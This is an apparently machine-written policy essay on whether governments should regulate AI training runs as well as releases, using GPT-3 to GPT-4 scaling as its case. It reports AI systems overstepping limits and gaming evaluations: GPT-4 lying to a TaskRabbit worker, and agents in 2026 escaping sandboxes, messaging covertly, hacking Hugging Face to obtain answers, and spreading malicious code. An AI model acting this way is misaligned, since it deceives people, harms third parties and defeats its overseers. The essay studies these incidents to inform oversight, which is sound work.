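# Regulating the scaling of language models: the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and the definition of a regulated training run

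## From GPT-3 to GPT-4: how the models were trained, tested and released

In artificial intelligence, scaling means building a new model in much the same way as the last one but with far more computing power. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, built its GPT series this way. It used roughly 65 times as much computing to train GPT-4, which it finished training in 2022, as it had used for GPT-3, which it published in 2020. No law required OpenAI to tell any government about this increase. A government could regulate such a model when the company offers it to the public, as it does with most products. It could also regulate the training itself, on the view that a large enough jump in what a developer's best model can do is a public matter even before the model is released. Choosing between these approaches takes some knowledge of how such models are made, and the step from GPT-3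 to GPT-4 is a good example.

### Weights, training and FLOP

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. To produce text, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the end and repeats the process. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the program combines with its input. The weights start as random values and are set by training, not by programmers.

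OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous collection of text. An algorithm measures the error, called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct token more probable. The model learns skills such as arithmetic or French at this stage because they help it predict the text, without anyone setting out to teach them.

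In the next stage, post-training, OpenAI paid people to write example answers and to rank GPT-4's outputs from best to worst. It trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used that model's scores as a reward signal to adjust GPT-4's weights further. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Most of the ability GPT-4 showed on exams was already present after pretraining, before OpenAI had a product it could sell. OpenAI compared the model before and after RLHF on the exams' multiple-choice questions and found that the two versions did equally well on average. Post-training made the model easier to direct; OpenAI said in its launch announcement that the pretrained model needs careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions".

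People usually measure the size of a training effort in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (Filan, 2024) explains a FLOP as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations during training, not the number per second. People write these large totals as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is ten times 10^23 FLOP.

### How much computing each model took

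OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, and the paper gives the total training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the same figure for GPT-3 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times as much, for Google's PaLM.

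OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 in early 2022, between GPT-3 and GPT-4. It had spent two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division, and it called GPT-3.5 a "test run" of the new system. Its engineers found bugs and fixed them before training GPT-4. The announcement that describes this work gives no figure for the computing used to train GPT-3.5.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withholds the model's size, hardware, training compute and how the dataset was built, citing competition and safety. Every figure in circulation for these is therefore an outside estimate. The most widely used estimate of training compute is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, often given as 2.1 × 10^25, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models. These two figures are 64 and 67 times GPT-3's total, which is why the increase is described as "roughly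 65 times".

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out the group's methods, says that estimating compute can be challenging. The group's list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives the basis for each estimate and the group's confidence in it. Some estimates are based on a model's size and the amount of data. Epoch AI inferred others from test scores, including its estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which it labels low-precision. If the GPT-4 figure were wrong by a factor of two, the step from GPT-3 would be somewhere between 32-fold and 130-fold. That would still be an enormous step, but an error of that size could easily put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

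### What changed in the test scores

All three models have scores on a few of the same tests. The broadest is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to physics. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test, reports GPT-3's score on it. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) gives GPT-3's results on three tests of science and common sense. The figures for the two later models come from OpenAI.

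| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 43.9% | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (school science, harder set) | 51.5% | 85.2% | 96.3% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 79.3% | 85.5% | 95.3% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 77.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Uniform Bar Exam, simulated | no score | 213 of 400 | 298 of 400 |

GPT-4 clearly scored higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, although the test conditions differed slightly because the testers did not always include the same number of worked examples before the question. Each MMLU question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. Measured from that baseline, GPT-3 covered a quarter of the distance to a perfect score and GPT-4 covered four fifths.

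GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were uneven. Both models scored 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition, GPT-4 did worse, scoring 30 out of 150 against GPT-3.5's 36. In competitive programming, GPT-4 ranked in the bottom 5%. OpenAI wrote that the difference between the two models could be subtle in casual conversation and showed once a task became complex enough. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the extra computing, because the data and methods changed too and OpenAI disclosed little about either.

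The bar exam result got the most attention, and it needs a correction. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of candidates, compared with around the bottom 10% for GPT-3.5. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), the paper by the team that ran the simulation, reports a total of about 297 points, above the pass mark everywhere the exam is in use. GPT-4 got 75% right on the multiple-choice part, compared with 50% for GPT-3.5 and a human average of 68%, according to *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, a news item from Katz's university, Illinois Tech.

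GPT-4's bar exam score is better supported than the percentile OpenAI reported for it. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found that OpenAI had documented no source for the percentile, but that score charts for the February sitting of the Illinois exam give a figure near the 90th. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July, and they score well below candidates in general. GPT-4 falls to about the 68th percentile against July candidates and about the 62nd against people taking the exam for the first time. Among those who passed, it is between the 45th and 48th percentiles overall and around the 15th on the essays. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but criticised the grading of the essays, which make up half the marks.

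None of this removes the 85-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Martínez calls the leap impressive. But it does show how far wrong a regulator could go by accepting a developer's headline number without checking it. The most widely quoted fact about GPT-4's abilities was off by 20 to 40 percentile points, depending on the comparison, and the corrected figures appeared in a journal the year after the launch.

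### What OpenAI could predict before the run was over

Developers spend heavily on scaling because its results are, up to a point, predictable. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that links the computing used to the loss at the end. OpenAI used this one for GPT-4:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the final loss and C is the training compute. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute will remove, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Every tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss above c by the same fraction. An engineer can train several small models, fit a, b and c to their results, and use the curve to predict the loss of a much larger model.

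Developers can use computing power to train a model with more weights or to train it on more text, and the balance affects how good the model is. *GPT-4 Predictions*, an outsider's attempt to forecast GPT-4 before its release, describes how to estimate the compute budget, work out the best split between weights and tokens for that budget, and calculate the resulting loss. The split comes from research on Chinchilla, a model from Google-owned DeepMind. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, but it trained on more than four times as much text and was the better model. A rule based on the number of weights would have wrongly ranked GPT-3 above it.

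Shortly after the GPT-4 training run began, and without looking at partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction was very accurate. By Epoch AI's estimate, a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, which was already two years old.

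Loss does not directly measure what a model can do, so OpenAI also tried to forecast something closer to a skill. It chose the pass rate, the share of attempts in which the model would solve programming problems from a collection called HumanEval. It assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) across problems would fall with training compute C as αC^(−k), where α and k are positive constants, and fitted the curve to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Before training ended, OpenAI recorded predictions for six groups of problems, sorted by difficulty. The predictions were close to the results, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

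The method did not cover the 15 hardest problems, which OpenAI left out because a pass rate close to zero is difficult or impossible to estimate. If the small models never solve a problem, there is no curve to extend. Performance can also change direction as models grow. On Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had got worse with size, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI wrote that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict". Scores on MMLU also rose abruptly with size. Three smaller versions of GPT-3 all scored about 25%, no better than guessing, while the full-sized one scored 43.9%. Brown and colleagues had found fairly smooth improvement with size on most of their tests, so jumps like this are the exception, but they are a large part of why some people want oversight to begin with training.

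### Seven months between training and release

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to the system card, the safety section of its technical report. OpenAI released the model to the public on 14 March 2023. The August date most likely marks the end of pretraining, because OpenAI kept retraining the model to make it safer in the months before release.

That same month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack the model, a practice called red-teaming. More than 50 took part, from fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. Some worked with an early version that followed instructions but had few safeguards. Testers who looked at weapons found that the model shortened their research, in some cases by several hours compared with ordinary search engines. However, many of its answers were vague or wrong, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical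 substances. Security specialists found that it was good at drafting phishing emails but poor at turning a software flaw into a working attack.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without human help. Its staff connected the model to a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. They then examined whether this program could keep itself running with a cloud server and a little money. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and setting up another language model on a new server. In one task, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, by hiring someone through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4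 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

Despite that episode, the Center judged GPT-4 ineffective at replicating on its own. The finding was limited because the Center could not fine-tune the model for the task and never had the final version, which could take in longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and the final version, but it launched GPT-4 without such tests, which no rule required.

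OpenAI took the wait before release seriously by the standards of the time, spending six months on safety work. It reported that the finished GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. It also hired forecasters to estimate how the launch might speed up competition between AI companies, and they predicted that a further six months' delay would reduce that effect. OpenAI launched the model in March without that delay and did not release the weights. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got access up to a usage limit, and software developers could join a waiting list.

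OpenAI said in the launch announcement that it had already been using GPT-4 internally, "with great impact", for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming. Staff also used it to help people evaluate AI outputs, and used a version of it to grade answers during GPT-4's own post-training. OpenAI did not say when any of this began.

These dates separate three moments at which a rule could apply:

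- **Training.** For GPT-4 this means the period up to August 2022, give or take the later retraining. A regulator who stepped in at the start would have found a plan for a very large computation and, soon afterwards, a forecast of its loss. There was no finished model to examine.
- **Internal use.** After August 2022 a working model existed, and the only people with access were OpenAI's staff and the testers and partners it had chosen. An inspector could have run any test the red-teamers ran.
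- **Release.** This came on 14 March 2023, when outsiders in general could first use the model. A law that dealt only with release would have had nothing to say before that day, or at most before the preparations for it.

The word "deployment" can mean either using a model inside the company or offering it to customers.

### The question reaches politics

Within days of the launch, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, issued *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The signatories argued that the time had come for two measures that OpenAI itself had written might be important at some point: independent review before training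 future systems, and an agreement to limit the growth of computing for new models.

Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter's signatories wanted a verifiable pause but had not explained how anyone would verify it. The threshold was also unclear. The letter refers to "more powerful" systems, while the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published a few days later, refers to models "larger than GPT-4" and stresses that the call concerned a very small pool of developers. Chinchilla had already shown that a smaller model could outperform a larger one. And since OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, a rival laboratory that wanted to comply could not have known for certain whether its next model exceeded the threshold.

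More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no pause followed. Six months later the physicist Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives had kept going because they were caught in a "race to the bottom". He also said he had never expected them to stop.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wanted regulation, but of a different kind. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be critical, and proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems, as The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported. He added, under oath, that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. That matched the length of the pause the letter had asked for, but Altman was describing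 only OpenAI's schedule.

GPT-4's training run has since become small by the standards of the leading developers. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 a single site could repeat it more than 20 times a month. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10^26 FLOP, about five times GPT-4's total, to train. Epoch AI extrapolates that there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

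## Reasons to oversee training as well as release

Four months after GPT-4's release, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments should oversee the most capable AI models before the public can use them. Several of them worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They thought ordinary product rules would fall short for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, during training or long afterwards. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once outsiders have access. Models also spread quickly through theft, leaks and open publication, after which nobody controls how people use them. The group proposed safety standards, a duty to register with and report to a regulator, and enforcement powers, possibly including licences.

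Most of those safety standards concerned the decision to release a model. Extending the argument to training takes some further steps. The full case has five premises:

1. A model can do serious harm before release: someone may steal its weights, it may act harmfully in testing or internal use, or it may help to build a stronger successor.
2. Developers cannot fully foresee what a larger training run will produce.
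3. Competition gives each developer too little reason to hold back.
4. Some releases, above all releases of weights, cannot be undone.
5. Large training runs are few, costly and visible, so a government can realistically oversee them.

The conclusion is that governments should oversee large training runs as well as releases. Oversight could be as light as requiring developers to notify a regulator or as strict as requiring a permit before training begins, and some of the premises support stricter oversight than others.

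### Harm before release

A model's weights are files, and a thief who copies them has the whole model without the filters that run on the developer's servers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company judged in early April 2026 that its Mythos model was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers, and then cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese companies have more to steal as American models and algorithms improve. Neither document describes a theft of weights. A hacker came fairly close in early 2023. The New York Times reported the following year that the hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and taken details of its technology, but had not reached the systems that held the models.

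Harm from a model's own actions was mostly hypothetical until 2026. That changed because developers began running their models as agents, programs that use a computer for hours or days to complete a task with little supervision.

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts its weights to favour behaviour that scored well. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and in many of these OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents in an internal software store during a training run on 12 May. Two weeks later an agent used the same store to reach the internet.

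In July OpenAI tested one of these models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck set up a message board in the software store, exploited unknown flaws to get online, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. Of the exercises that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but had read online that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the many agents that kept attacking did not improve their scores.

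The model responsible was a research prototype "never intended for public release", according to OpenAI's (2026) update to its first notice of the incident. A law that took effect only at release would not have covered it. OpenAI also missed several chances to act. In late May, one of its teams saw message-board activity, along with internet access that was forbidden. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

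OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found four incidents, covering seven test runs, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during the hacking tests it runs before release. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly reasoned that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Anthropic's first search missed the oldest incident, which took place in January and was found only in August.

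Anthropic's first report, in July, treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that judgement. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. As with the bar exam percentile, the developer's first account needed correcting, though this time the developer made the correction.

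The third set of evidence comes from a government. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking challenge on two simulated networks in July 2026. It deliberately left the internet on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) together give these results:

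| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where one was available. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found in follow-up experiments that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked, it said that attacking would harm real people.

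AISI's test is weaker evidence for this premise than the OpenAI case. AISI had allowed internet access, so no agent escaped from its sandbox. Some customers also already had access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers through an invitation-only programme for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Newer models behave better in tests of this kind. Anthropic rebuilt a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The two newer models also had the lowest rates in a separate test of biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. In the rebuilt exercise, however, they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their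 surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

A sceptic could accept all these facts but blame only poor laboratory security, and argue that the law should require better containment rather than regulate training. The developers had removed their usual safeguards for the tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack, and Anthropic believes that properly sealed environments would have prevented its four incidents.

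I think that is mostly right about the remedy, but a containment rule is still a rule about what a developer does before release.

 

The OpenAI agents first reached the internet during training, so even an inspection at the end of the run would have come too late. The incidents are a strong reason to require containment, monitoring and prompt reporting from the start of training, but a much weaker reason to require permission to train.

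A model can also do harm indirectly, by speeding up work on its successor. If each model helps to build a better one, abilities could grow faster than anyone can test them, inside a company and before any release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. That shows heavy internal use, but not how much it speeds up research. Outside scrutiny of such use has barely started. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies took part voluntarily.

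The premise was weak for GPT-4 in 2022. Testers had found little that the model could do by itself, and OpenAI's own use of it contributed only modestly to later models. Theft was the most realistic danger, but a stolen copy would have given only limited help with weapons or hacking.

### What developers can foresee

Six months before GPT-4 finished training, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) described how a model's loss falls smoothly as developers add computing, data and weights, but a specific ability can appear abruptly. This can happen because the loss is an average over a large body of text, and any single task is a tiny part of that text. The paper compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season.

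Language models can improve abruptly at a task as they grow, and arithmetic is a clear example. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion weights got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80% right. Gopher, a DeepMind model, scored under 30% on the MMLU benchmark at sizes below 6 billion weights and 60% at 280 billion. A Google model's success rate at writing programs barely changed over a hundredfold increase in size, then rose from 6% to 13% with the next doubling.

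Some of this abruptness comes from gaps in the data. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 tested no version between 13 billion and 175 billion weights, so the climb in arithmetic may have been gradual. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring rules explain much of the rest. Suppose that a sum has a three-digit answer and that a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Under a rule that accepts only complete answers, its score is:

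score = p^3

If p rises from 0.20 to 0.43 and then to 0.93, the score goes from 0.8% to 8% to 80%, which is very close to GPT-3's results. The score grows a hundredfold even though the underlying skill grows less than fivefold. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the reported jumps in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing or close to it. When they switched to measures that gave partial credit, the jumps they examined became smooth curves.

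This is a good explanation of many jumps, but it gives a regulator limited reassurance. A ten-step cyberattack fails if any step fails, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters for safety. A smooth curve is also useful only if someone can predict it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) made some progress on this by training small models further on a particular task and using the results to predict when larger models could do it without that extra training. In some cases this worked for models with up to four times the training compute, but GPT-4 used about 65 times as much as GPT-3. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data and found predictable scaling on specific tasks in only 39% of cases.

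The incidents of 2026 showed that developers can also be surprised by what a model tends to do with its abilities. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of behaviour as severe as that of Mythos 5. Some of the causes may be easier to see during training than afterwards. When OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to its prototype, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common during the run.

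Anthropic tested the connection by training a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of the environments in its own training mix for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. An inspector with access to the training process could ask about that figure, but one who saw only the finished model would find the problem only if they ran the right test.

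If OpenAI cannot foresee what a training run will produce, a regulator reading its plan cannot either. Unpredictability is therefore a much stronger reason to run checks during training and straight after it than to approve or reject the plan beforehand. Amodei gives a related reason for Anthropic's preference for transparency laws in 2023 and 2024. He says the risks were still too unclear, and detailed rules might have missed the important ones.

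This premise did hold for GPT-4, whose loss OpenAI could forecast much better than its skills.

### Competition between developers

Suppose two developers can each move fast or carefully. Moving fast against a careful rival wins customers and talent, while being careful against a fast rival loses them and leaves most of the danger in place. Each does better by moving fast whatever the other does, even if both would rather they were both careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies after the Hugging Face break-in.

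A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in that break-in, employees of the leading companies made much the same argument in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,224 signatures when the blogger thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that abilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They argued that society may need more time, but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

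The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which partly explains who signed. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. A little under half of the early signatures came from Anthropic. On the first day, an outsider used LinkedIn staff figures to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, complained that the wording was too mild for the size of the danger.

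The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies feel the pressure, but weaker evidence for any particular law. The signatories agreed only that the option to slow down should exist, and large developers might gain from rules that smaller rivals find hard to meet.

Developers sometimes slow or pause work voluntarily. After the July break-in, OpenAI delayed its main reinforcement learning runs and locked away the prototype's weights. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, a day before disclosing its role in the break-in, OpenAI described pausing another unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic discarded three days of training in February after signs of cheating, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It also moved roughly 150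 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) theorizes that this happens because a company that behaves responsibly attracts good staff. They tell the firms they turned down why they chose it, and those firms then copy the practice. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top".

These pauses show that competition does not remove all restraint. But they lasted from days to about a month, and several followed an embarrassing failure. Anthropic admits that by the spring it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Amodei accepts that the race to the bottom is very real, and now wants legislation.

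A more basic problem, which good intentions do not solve, is that a company tends to spend too little on preventing accidents when others bear part of the harm. Part of the harm from OpenAI's mistakes fell on Hugging Face, and part of the harm from Anthropic's fell on the owners of fifteen computers that installed a malicious package. Economists call such harm an externality, and it would exist even if a developer had no competitors.

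In a September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to pace their work together. An agreement between companies may not be simpler than a law, however, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. One of the OpenAI signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* raised this problem. Governments can remove that obstacle and check that every company keeps to the agreement.

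This premise was only partly true in 2022. OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4 but decided against the longer delay that its forecasters had linked to less racing. The pressure then mainly affected the release date, but by 2026 it also affected training.

### Releases that cannot be undone

When a company offers a model through its own servers, it can add filters, block users or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, run it privately and train the safeguards out of it. *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, makes this contrast and adds that attackers generally have the advantage. For example, a model could help to develop a vaccine against a deliberately released disease, but many people would die before the vaccine was ready.

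Developers could try to make a model safe before release by removing dangerous material from its training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Someone with the weights and suitable data may be able to restore the missing knowledge.

Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used open models of its own to reconstruct the July attack, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued afterwards that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI. Shortly before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, supporters of open weights published their own letter. Anthropic did not sign it, but has said that it never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

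The premise that publishing a model's weights is irreversible mainly supports regulating release. A government could address that concern by requiring tests before publication, without regulating training. The premise supports oversight of training only in combination with the risk of theft. A stolen model is in effect an unintended open-weight release, and theft can happen as soon as useful weights exist. Governments therefore have a reason to require strong security while a large model is still in training, because a security check just before release would come months after a thief could first have taken it.

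Developers could not recall some models of this period after releasing them. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked onto the internet within about a week after Meta offered them only to approved researchers, and Meta could not get them back. GPT-4's launch was reversible, since OpenAI kept the weights and could have withdrawn the service at any time.

### Large runs as a point of control

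The first four premises give reasons to want oversight, and the last concerns whether it would work. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that computing power is easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to provide them, and regulators can count chips and operations. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and leave little physical trace.

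GPT-4 fits this description well. It was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Sam Altman said in 2023 that it had cost more than 100 million dollars. OpenAI trained it on a supercomputer it had designed with Microsoft, so a regulator with a list of the world's largest AI clusters would have had few companies to contact.

Someone can see a data centre from the road, or estimate its electricity use, without knowing whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Nobody outside OpenAI and its partners could have told from the building that GPT-4 was in training. A rule would therefore need to require developers to report their training runs, and regulators could check those reports against the physical evidence.

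The description fits 2026 less well. A small agency could still follow the 30 or so models that Epoch AI expects above 10^26 FLOP by early 2027. But the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in was one of several research models that OpenAI was putting through reinforcement learning at about the same time. A developer can pretrain one model at great expense and then make many variants of it, each with different abilities and tendencies. Counting only the large pretraining runs would miss the later training in which the agents' troubling behaviour became more common.

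There are still few companies that can do this work at the frontier, so the premise is stronger as a claim about developers than about individual runs.

### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Biology offers a precedent for overseeing the creation of something dangerous as well as its distribution. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board first asked the journals to withhold details, then reversed itself, and both papers appeared in 2012. The viruses already existed in the laboratories when officials began arguing about publication.

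The American government moved its oversight to an earlier stage. In 2014 it paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a review before funding. Reviewers had to consider whether a project could reasonably be expected to create an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential, whether a safer method would answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. In May 2025 President Trump suspended funding for dangerous work of this kind until officials had written a stricter policy.

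AI is comparable because an accident can happen in the laboratory, long before anyone publishes or sells anything. The July incidents make the comparison much stronger than it was in 2022, when GPT-4 could do little by itself.

The comparison with pathogen research fails in several ways. The 2017 review worked through federal grants, so the government could enforce it by withholding money. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for training with private capital, so a government would need a law that applies to them directly. Biologists also have graded containment standards, developed over decades, that specify the equipment and procedures for each type of pathogen. AI developers were still working out theirs in the summer of 2026, after their agents had got out. Refusing a flu experiment sacrifices some scientific knowledge, while refusing a training run could also deprive the public of a widely useful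 product, which makes a presumption against going ahead harder to defend.

The most important difference is that a reviewer can predict less about a training run than about a virus experiment. Fouchier and Kawaoka set out to change one property of one virus, and a panel could have judged the danger from the proposal. Even so, US government auditors found in 2023 that the phrase "reasonably anticipated" in the review policy was too vague to apply consistently. A developer that scales up a language model is trying to improve almost everything at once and cannot list the results in advance.

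## Reasons to leave training alone and regulate use or release

If nobody can list in advance what a training run will produce, a government might do better to wait and see what people do with the model. Several prominent computer scientists hold this view, including some sharp critics of the large AI companies. Their arguments vary a lot in strength, and several are strong objections to making developers ask permission to train but very weak objections to making them report their training runs.

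### Harm comes from use

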